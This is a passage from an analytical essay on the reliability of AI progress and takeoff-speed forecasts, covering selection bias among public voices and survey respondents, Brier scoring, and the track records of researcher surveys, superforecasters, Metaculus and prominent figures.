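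*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated the original claim in April 2026, almost ten years after the correction, as evidence that nobody can yet judge how reliable AGI forecasts are. This comparison isn't a good reason to doubt the forecasts, but there are others, including the lack of feedback that Armstrong and Sotala themselves stressed.

### How a minority can supply most of the voices

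Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect a fast takeoff and 800 don't. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second speak publicly, the public hears from 10 researchers who expect a fast takeoff and 8 who don't, so 56% of the speakers expect one, compared with 20% of all researchers.

A survey of the same researchers would be less distorted if the two groups responded at similar rates. Suppose the response rate is 15% among those who expect a fast takeoff and 12% among the others. The survey then receives 30 answers from the first group and 96 from the second, so 24% of respondents expect a fast takeoff.

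The calculation also works backwards. It is easiest with odds, meaning the number of people who expect a fast takeoff for each person who doesn't:

true odds = observed odds / k

People who expect a fast takeoff are k times as likely to speak publicly as people who don't. Here k is 5, and the odds among the public voices are 10 to 8, or 1.25. Dividing 1.25 by 5 gives 0.25, or one person who expects a fast takeoff for every four who don't, which is the 20% we started with.

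The trouble is that nobody has measured k. The same 18 voices, or the same 126 survey answers, could come from very different professions:

| Value of k | True share, if 10 of 18 voices expect a fast takeoff | True share, if 30 of 126 survey answers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 1 | 56% | 24% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 38% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% |

So the mathematics doesn't rule out selection bias in a survey, but k is probably closer to 1. Answering a survey is anonymous and takes a few minutes, and people usually decide whether to take part before they see most of the questions. Writing a book or giving an interview takes much more effort, so people with a strong message are more likely to do it.

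Hearing from more people doesn't help if k stays the same. If everyone became twice as likely to speak, there would be 36 voices, and 20 of them, still 56%, would expect a fast takeoff. With so few voices, even someone who knew that k was 5 could get a misleading estimate by chance. Their estimate would have been 14% if 8 of the 18 voices had expected a fast takeoff, and 29% if 12 had.

The effects of successive stages of selection multiply. If reporters also quote each person who expects a fast takeoff twice as often as each person who doesn't, k rises from 5 to 10, and the fifth of the profession that expects a fast takeoff supplies 71% of the quotes.

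Survey organisers could estimate k fairly easily by asking respondents whether they had spoken publicly about takeoff in the past year. The answers would still come only from people who respond to surveys, but they would be much better than a guess.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the public debate with the profession's views, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They believe a few powerful voices dominate the debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 5% that mentioned hype.

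That suggests that famous people who warn of extinction do have unusual priorities. However, a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The same survey found that 51% of respondents considered AGI inevitable and 24% did not, so belief in very capable AI is not limited to a few outspoken people. O'Donovan and colleagues report no figures on takeoff speed.

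### Reasons to speak up or keep quiet

In the example, people who expect a fast takeoff speak more readily, but academic stigma could discourage them from speaking. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought their peers kept quiet for fear of looking like cranks. If stigma halved the speaking rate of people who expect a fast takeoff, from 5% to 2.5%, they would make up 5 of the 13 people who speak, or 38%.

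A survey on a related subject offers indirect evidence of such silence. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked people about the timing of digital minds (computers with experiences of their own) and asked them to guess their group's median answer. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Non-experts guessed their group's median almost exactly.

One possible explanation is that experts hide their belief in short timelines, so each underestimates how many others share it. Another is that people with short timelines were more likely to take the survey, in which case the guess of 32% may have been closer to the truth about the profession. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Opinions about conscious machines may carry more stigma than opinions about takeoff.

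Company confidentiality is harder to correct for because it could suppress either view. Employees may be unable to say whether research inside their company is speeding up or stalling, and the company chooses which results to publish. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that it may become harder to hear from researchers as more AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. This gives companies a clear reason to predict powerful AI soon. Their incentive to predict a fast takeoff is less obvious. Investors may like the idea of rapid growth, but governments may respond to talk of an uncontrollable intelligence explosion with new rules.

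The people who promote a company's forecasts may be different from those who build its models, and some industry researchers worry about hype. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7% of those working in firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of those at universities and research organisations.

People also suspect AI forecasters of more personal motives. One old theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that they predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This test didn't use the faulty expert column. AI Impacts also found almost no relationship between people's age and how far away they thought AI was.

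A second theory is that experts favour dates 15 to 25 years away because these are near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. In Armstrong's corrected figures, predictions still cluster at 10 to 25 years for every group except "others". But the clustering doesn't show why people choose these dates, since they may pick them because they sound reasonable.

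Incentives can also change what people say when they speak. The formula for k can't correct for this, because it assumes that everyone who speaks gives their real opinion. If a founder privately expects a slow takeoff but talks about an explosion to impress investors, that founder will be counted in the wrong group even if the estimated speaking rates are accurate.

### Whom the surveys miss

Some sceptics refuse to answer surveys because they object to the questions. When Müller and Bostrom invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, to take their survey, he replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

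To find out whether other nonrespondents felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to take part. Three did. Two, from the group of most-cited AI authors, expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, and the third, a conference participant, expected it later than the median. This is slight evidence against the idea that nonrespondents are mostly sceptics, but the other 25 still did not take part, and they may have included the strongest sceptics.

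In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire answered no questions. Many more never opened it. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who declined to take part because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though Grace thinks this is too high.

Even if 10% of nonrespondents refused on principle, most results would change little. About 15,700 people did not respond, so 10% would be about 1,570 people. If half of the respondents hold some view, none of those 1,570 do, and the remaining nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the true share would be about 46%. The result would be much further off only if refusals on principle were far more common than the poll suggests, or if the other nonrespondents also differed from the respondents.

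Enthusiasm for the subject can also skew the sample. A handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received their invitations, but apparently nobody did so for colleagues without that interest.

Surveys may also miss staff at frontier AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found participants through papers posted online, and 77% of those who answered worked at universities or research organisations. They emailed 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, which gives the 4% response rate that AI Impacts criticised. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

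Omitting company researchers matters less when a survey is used to measure the profession's opinion than when it is used to predict events, because these researchers see the newest models first. Suppose a survey perfectly records the views of 20,000 published researchers, 20% of whom expect a fast takeoff, but omits 500 company researchers who all expect one. Including them would raise the share expecting a fast takeoff only to 22%.

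### Selected for optimism, but possibly better informed

A group that selected itself for optimism can still be right. Doctors who specialise in a rare cancer probably believed from the start that it could be treated, but they also know more about it than other doctors. Their optimism may partly reflect who chose the specialty, but it would be a mistake to ignore what they have learned since.

These influences are hard to separate by comparing people at a single point in time. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking carefully about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Time spent in the field had no significant effect on forecasts for human-level AI, so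 the survey doesn't support the idea that experience leads researchers to expect it sooner, but each group in that comparison had only 36 to 65 members.

A better test is whether optimists' forecasts come true. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts by 421 people, a highly self-selected group, since most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

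These forecasters did not generally overestimate AI progress in 2025, as they should have if they had merely been carried away. Their median forecast was too high on only one of five AI benchmarks, and they expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

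People who work on AI don't always expect faster progress than outsiders do. On eight-hour software tasks, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median superforecaster expected faster progress than its median expert.

The 2025 forecasts are evidence against dismissing people merely because they chose to take part. They are weaker evidence that optimists know more, because even the cautious members of this group were optimists by ordinary standards. 90% of the group expected human-level AI by 2040. A fairer test would include people like Dreyfus, who thought the whole exercise was a waste of time. The forecasts also covered only one year of benchmark scores, company revenues and similar measures. Someone can predict those well and still be quite wrong about what happens once AI takes over AI research.

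## Track records of the different sources

The most direct way to find out which sources forecast AI well is to compare their old forecasts with what happened. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers, superforecasters and famous people made many forecasts that have now come due, about what AI would be able to do and when, and how it would affect the world.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of a forecaster's squared errors:

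Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the person gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same five events:

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ana's penalty | Ben | Ben's penalty |
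|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.124** | | **0.2** |

Both forecasters gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on four of the five questions. Ben scored better on those four because his forecasts were more confident, but his one confident mistake lowered his score by more than he had gained on them.

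Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That person's Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.21. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who can tell days with a 90% chance of rain from days with a 10% chance scores 0.09.

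Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, since anyone can get a perfect score by predicting that the sun will rise. It also helps to compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Scores on yes-or-no questions with a deadline don't measure how close a forecast was. Someone who was sure an event would happen in time gets the same penalty whether it happens a day late or never happens.

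### Researchers' milestone forecasts

In the 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened. Six milestones had come late or were overdue, and six had come early. The only miss outside the researchers' 90% range was the video game *Angry Birds*, where AI still couldn't beat the best human players. The researchers had picked the right year, 2023, for the history essay.

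The 2022 survey covered the same milestones, but its forecasts were much worse. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of them, all before the median forecast date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI beat poker champions in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

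The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The eight milestones that arrived much earlier than forecast are better evidence. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived that early.

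Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a reasonable-sounding number of years instead of forecasting a date. Someone who thinks "hard but not impossible" means six years will answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer will look much better than the second, although the reasoning was the same. The data partly support this, since the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

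The 2016 survey has also proved inaccurate. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and the 2022 survey's was 2037. AI had done this by September 2026 at the latest, when it settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first forecast was about 40 years too late and the second about 11.

The forecasts in the 2023 survey, taken after ChatGPT's release, have had less time to be proved wrong. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. On the benchmark PostTrainBench, AI systems already give small models further training, though not as well as people do.

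### Superforecasters and expert panels

Skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%.

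Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The result for MATH was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was at the 66th. Both are near the middle, where most outcomes should fall if a forecaster is well calibrated.

The largest comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which 169 people entered in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred:

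| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Experts were clearly less wrong about AI than forecasters in the XPT, but in Steinhardt's contests they underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that one group predicts AI progress better, although the XPT is the more recent and larger test.

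Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts generally expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology rather than special insight into AI.

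Individual participants, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

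LEAP's panel also started with a forecast that was too low, predicting a score of 14% on a difficult coding benchmark in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the question can't resolve below 33% because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already reached that score. But a reader pointed out under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the forecast implied about two. A difference of three problems is too small to show precisely how much the panel underestimates progress.

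### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

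Two Millennium Prize problems were solved with AI within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that as many as 10,000 agents worked on the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

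The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, since the event happened before then, and its Brier penalty is only 0.16. The shorter-range forecasts did worse, with penalties of 0.64 for the 20% forecast for 2030 and 0.81 for the 10% forecast for 2027.

A single event can shift the odds between estimates, but it can't refute even the 10% one, since one in ten events with that probability should happen. Suppose someone thought the true chance by 2027 was equally likely to be 10%, as the panel estimated, or 50%. The event is five times as probable if the chance was 50%, so that person should now favour 50% by five to one. For 2040, the event is only one and a half times as probable under a rival estimate of 90% as under the panel's 60%, so it hardly helps to decide between them. The second proof adds some evidence, but less than an independent event would, because both proofs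 depended on the same general improvement in models.

The events are stronger evidence against some of the reasons experts gave. Several who gave low probabilities thought that current kinds of AI couldn't do such creative mathematics, and some expected it to need entirely new architectures. An expert who gave 10% for that reason made a more informative mistake than one who based the same 10% on how rarely anyone solves these problems.

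Others gave low probabilities because of the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof, so neither proof can win it before late 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that LEAP relies on five expert mathematicians to decide what counts as substantial help. If LEAP's organisers also wait for the prize, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the people who gave it 10% will score well even though the event had already happened.

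Metaculus forecasters were also surprised. In November 2025 they gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). In June 2026, three months before the Navier-Stokes proof, a much smaller group of 17 answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) with a median of December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which explains some but hardly all of the nine-year gap between the proof and their median.

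Prominent people also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected his company and a team of mathematicians to solve one within "a year or year and a half". A rival, OpenAI, solved one about two months after his deadline, so he was strictly wrong, but much closer than the median expert. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A week before OpenAI announced its result, its staff set their newest model to work on all six remaining problems, and "we didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI's staff had far more information than the LEAP panel, but it gave them at most a few days'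 warning.

### Self-selected forecasters

The AI Digest survey collected forecasts from 421 self-selected enthusiasts at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
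| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially given how fast progress was. Some respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was 2%. The biggest benchmark error was on Cybench, and Epoch AI suspects that some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

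The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Its starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents would have guessed too low even from the correct figure. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, and it grew by a factor of 4.8.

They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in three areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge accuracy.

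The survey also tested a few people known for expecting a fast takeoff, including staff at the AI Futures Project. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These impressive results make it hard to dismiss the three as cranks. But the list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names beside their forecasts, and people who do badly have less reason to agree. Larsen and Kokotajlo also did worst on RE-Bench, the question closest to the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

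Metaculus has a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The Metaculus community clearly beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but its advantage was smaller on the AI questions (0.88 points, compared with 1.25 overall). This could mean AI is harder to forecast, or only that the site asked harder questions about it.

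### Dated claims by prominent figures

Famous people seldom state probabilities, so their predictions are difficult to score. When Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year, he could have meant 60% or 90%. If the claim failed, the Brier penalty would be 0.36 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. A grader can usually say only whether the prediction came true. jessicata, who has collected and graded AI predictions on the forum LessWrong every year since 2023, reached these verdicts on four of them:

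| Who and when | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | False |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | End of 2025 | Correct |
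| Brundage, 2025 | AI capable of causing a very serious incident seems likely to arrive this year | End of 2025 | Probably false |

Musk's case is the clearest. In 2025 he moved his predicted date, saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. "For sure" means a probability of 100%, so if he is wrong again, his forecast will get the worst possible score.

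Amodei's claim is harder to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. Commenters on jessicata's post disagreed over whether to count lines or useful work, and one linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. Eight months after his deadline, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. He was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. A prediction in March 2025 that AI would never write most of a leading company's code would have looked correct in September, but would have been proven wrong by the following May.

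A forecast by Aidan McLau, who posts about AI online, shows the same problem. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his penalty is 0.36, whereas an expert who gave 10% would have received 0.01. But a different OpenAI model solved one about eight months after his deadline. If LEAP's probabilities rise evenly between 2030 and 2040, its median expert's probability reaches 50% in about 2037. McLau's expectation was much closer to the real date, but he still scores badly on the yes-or-no question.

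Marcus deserves credit for a specific prediction that came true. One commenter thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do another of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but two successes would still have been well below the limit of four. However, the prediction was fairly safe, and it is weak evidence about who will win the bet, which runs until the end of 2027 and covers much more ambitious work.

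Over two months in late 2025, Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to marvelling at them. This change of mind can't go in the table because he was mainly judging the tools he had, and companies released better ones during that time. He may have been right both times. But an expert's low opinion of current AI can go out of date quickly, and the expert may no longer hold it when a journalist quotes it a year later.

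### How scorecards mislead

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, but forecasters in the XPT and the AI Digest survey mostly underestimated it. A selection effect can explain the difference, since striking public predictions come mostly from optimists. jessicata mentions this and calls the list a convenience sample, but a reader who saw only the verdicts could wrongly conclude that experts always exaggerate.

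A list of only someone's failed predictions, or only their successful ones, doesn't show how often they are right, even if every entry is accurate. Suppose a good forecaster makes fifty predictions with 80% confidence and ten fail, as that confidence level implies. A critic could make the forecaster look terrible by listing only those ten. An admirer could list only the successes. For example, in 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year, and after the Navier-Stokes proof he looks very perceptive.

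The remedy is to choose the predictions before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then grade all of them. In 2025, jessicata did the first part by recording dozens of predictions about later years. Until someone grades a complete set, the record of prominent figures as a group is mostly anecdotal. In Todd's comparison over 18 months, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, a better result than the best-known failures would suggest.

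### Tetlock on fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and later scored them against what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the forecasts were poor on average and less accurate than simple statistical rules. The XPT's participants had much the same problem.

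Tetlock found that how experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or credentials. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, he called some of them hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and others foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, apparently because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

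He also found that experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate and more overconfident. This is probably because confident people with a simple story make better guests than people who qualify their claims. Fame may also encourage overconfidence, and the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

Tetlock's finding is a good reason not to treat fame as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the famous people in AI are wrong. His experts forecast elections, wars and economies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 survey, notes that progress in many technologies has been far more regular than politics. If one trend dominates a field, a hedgehog whose big idea is that trend can beat the foxes for years. AI company leaders also have inside information about unreleased models, while television pundits have nothing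 comparable about the next election. The finding compares famous experts with less famous ones, so it applies as much to a celebrated sceptic like Marcus as to Musk.

Tetlock's work is better applied to how someone argues. Jack Clark gives his forecast for automated AI research with a probability, a date and a list of evidence against it, as a fox would, while Musk's "for sure" sounds more like a hedgehog. This is only a modest reason to take Clark's number more seriously, because Tetlock's results are averages over hundreds of people.

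### Whether any takeoff question has resolved

No question about takeoff speed itself has resolved. The researcher surveys' questions are about what happens once machines that don't exist yet have been built, and the period to be timed on Metaculus had not begun by late July 2026. The results so far test only forecasts of capabilities, dates and effects.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty for forecasts of human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The XPT tested one possible substitute by checking whether its most accurate participants shared a view of the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they did not, and that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The differences in accuracy may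 have been too small, and 38 questions too few, to reveal a connection. For now, though, the views of the most accurate forecasters can't settle the argument about takeoff.

In 2025 the AI researcher known as davidad guessed that the self-improvement loop for algorithms would probably be closed by December 2026. That date is near, and people still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind, so the guess looks wrong, though he didn't define "closed". Even if he had been right, his guess was about when the process would start, not how fast it would go.

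The first real test may come from a small pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. The study's deadline for a threefold acceleration is the end of 2028. AI has already outscored human experts on RE-Bench, in an evaluation covering five of its seven tasks, but the study's participants had not expected that to mean much for the pace of progress.

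## How to weight the sources

No forecast of takeoff speed can be checked yet, so nobody can weight the sources by their accuracy on this question. Instead, people tend to trust broad surveys of researchers, trust the people closest to the work, or treat all opinion as secondary to models and measurements of AI progress.

### Surveys, insiders or measurements

Broad surveys dilute the views of people who went into the field because they expected great things from it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this as the reason for looking beyond those who work directly on AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who think a few powerful voices dominate the debate, hold a similar view. A survey also puts the same questions to many people, so it can show how much their answers differ.

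But doing AI research and forecasting AI progress are different skills. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish papers as a specialist in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Surveys also go out of date, however representative their samples are. In 2023 the median respondent to the survey by Grace's team gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. Less than three years later, Anthropic's models were completing about a quarter of the company's research and engineering work with only high-level supervision.

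Insiders see the next generation of models months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours says that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic, and guesses that their dates may be only a few years too early. But insiders' advantage is in knowing what current and upcoming models can do. Nobody at any company has seen what happens after AI takes over all of AI research, so insiders rely on much the same theories as everyone else to predict it. Their employers, shares and colleagues may also influence what they say.

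80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group and concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI soon. It compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. It would be unwise to board just because the other 70% disagree. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't settle how likely the explosion is, since most people would stay off the plane even if the true chance were 3%.

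Cunningham and colleagues make the clearest case for putting measurements first. They say that arguably the most important empirical task is to estimate how strong the feedback loop is and when it might become self-sustaining. 80,000 Hours also prefers to reason "bottom up", from the causes of progress.

A model can expose a bottleneck that enthusiastic users overlook. Staff whose own work had become a thousand times faster would truthfully report miraculous progress, even if slower tasks elsewhere limited the whole company to a modest gain.

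However, the models depend on opinions too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on their capability index raises research productivity by about 9%. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold gain, which Anthropic's staff reported in a poll, over the 16 points that separate two of Anthropic's AI models. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4%, and if it were tenfold, the figure would be about 15%, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

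The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and one of the estimates the paper lists is tenfold. With that estimate and the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the present 9% would already exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues' list of the best evidence for acceleration also includes Jack Clark's 60% forecast and the results of METR's pilot study, both of which are opinions.

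Measurements should carry the most weight in judging whether AI progress is speeding up now. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the existing data come from a time when people still did much of the work.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

When a famous person predicts a fast takeoff, it helps to ask how much likelier the prediction would be if a fast takeoff were really coming than if it were not. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a change in probability:

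new odds = old odds × (probability of the statement if the claim is true / probability of the statement if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. A company leader then predicts one. The reader thinks there was a 90% chance the leader would say this if a fast takeoff were coming, and a 70% chance if it were not, since such predictions also attract investors and staff. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, raises them to 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%. The leader may be sincere, but the prediction is weak evidence because the reader expected to hear it either way.

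With the same numbers, the leader's failure to predict a fast takeoff would be much more informative. Its probability is 0.1 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.3 if not, so it would lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 8%. Statements against a person's interests or habits can therefore count for more. A lifelong critic of AI, for example, might predict a fast takeoff with probability 0.3 if one were coming and 0.05 if not. The critic's prediction would then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%. For most readers, a statement from Yann LeCun that he now expected an intelligence explosion should matter far more than another from Elon Musk.

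A company's interests aren't always obvious. Google DeepMind's report that it had found no significant speed-up seems to go against its interests, because investors like to hear that AI is accelerating the company's work, but it may also reassure governments considering regulation. The report deserves attention mainly because it is based on an index and a count of code changes.

Such data are usually harder to slant than a general impression, and outsiders can put them into their own models. Figures on spending are especially useful because a company loses money if it spends badly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thinks the AI labour is worth having. The figure doesn't show how big the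 share is, though, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% would be 100-fold.

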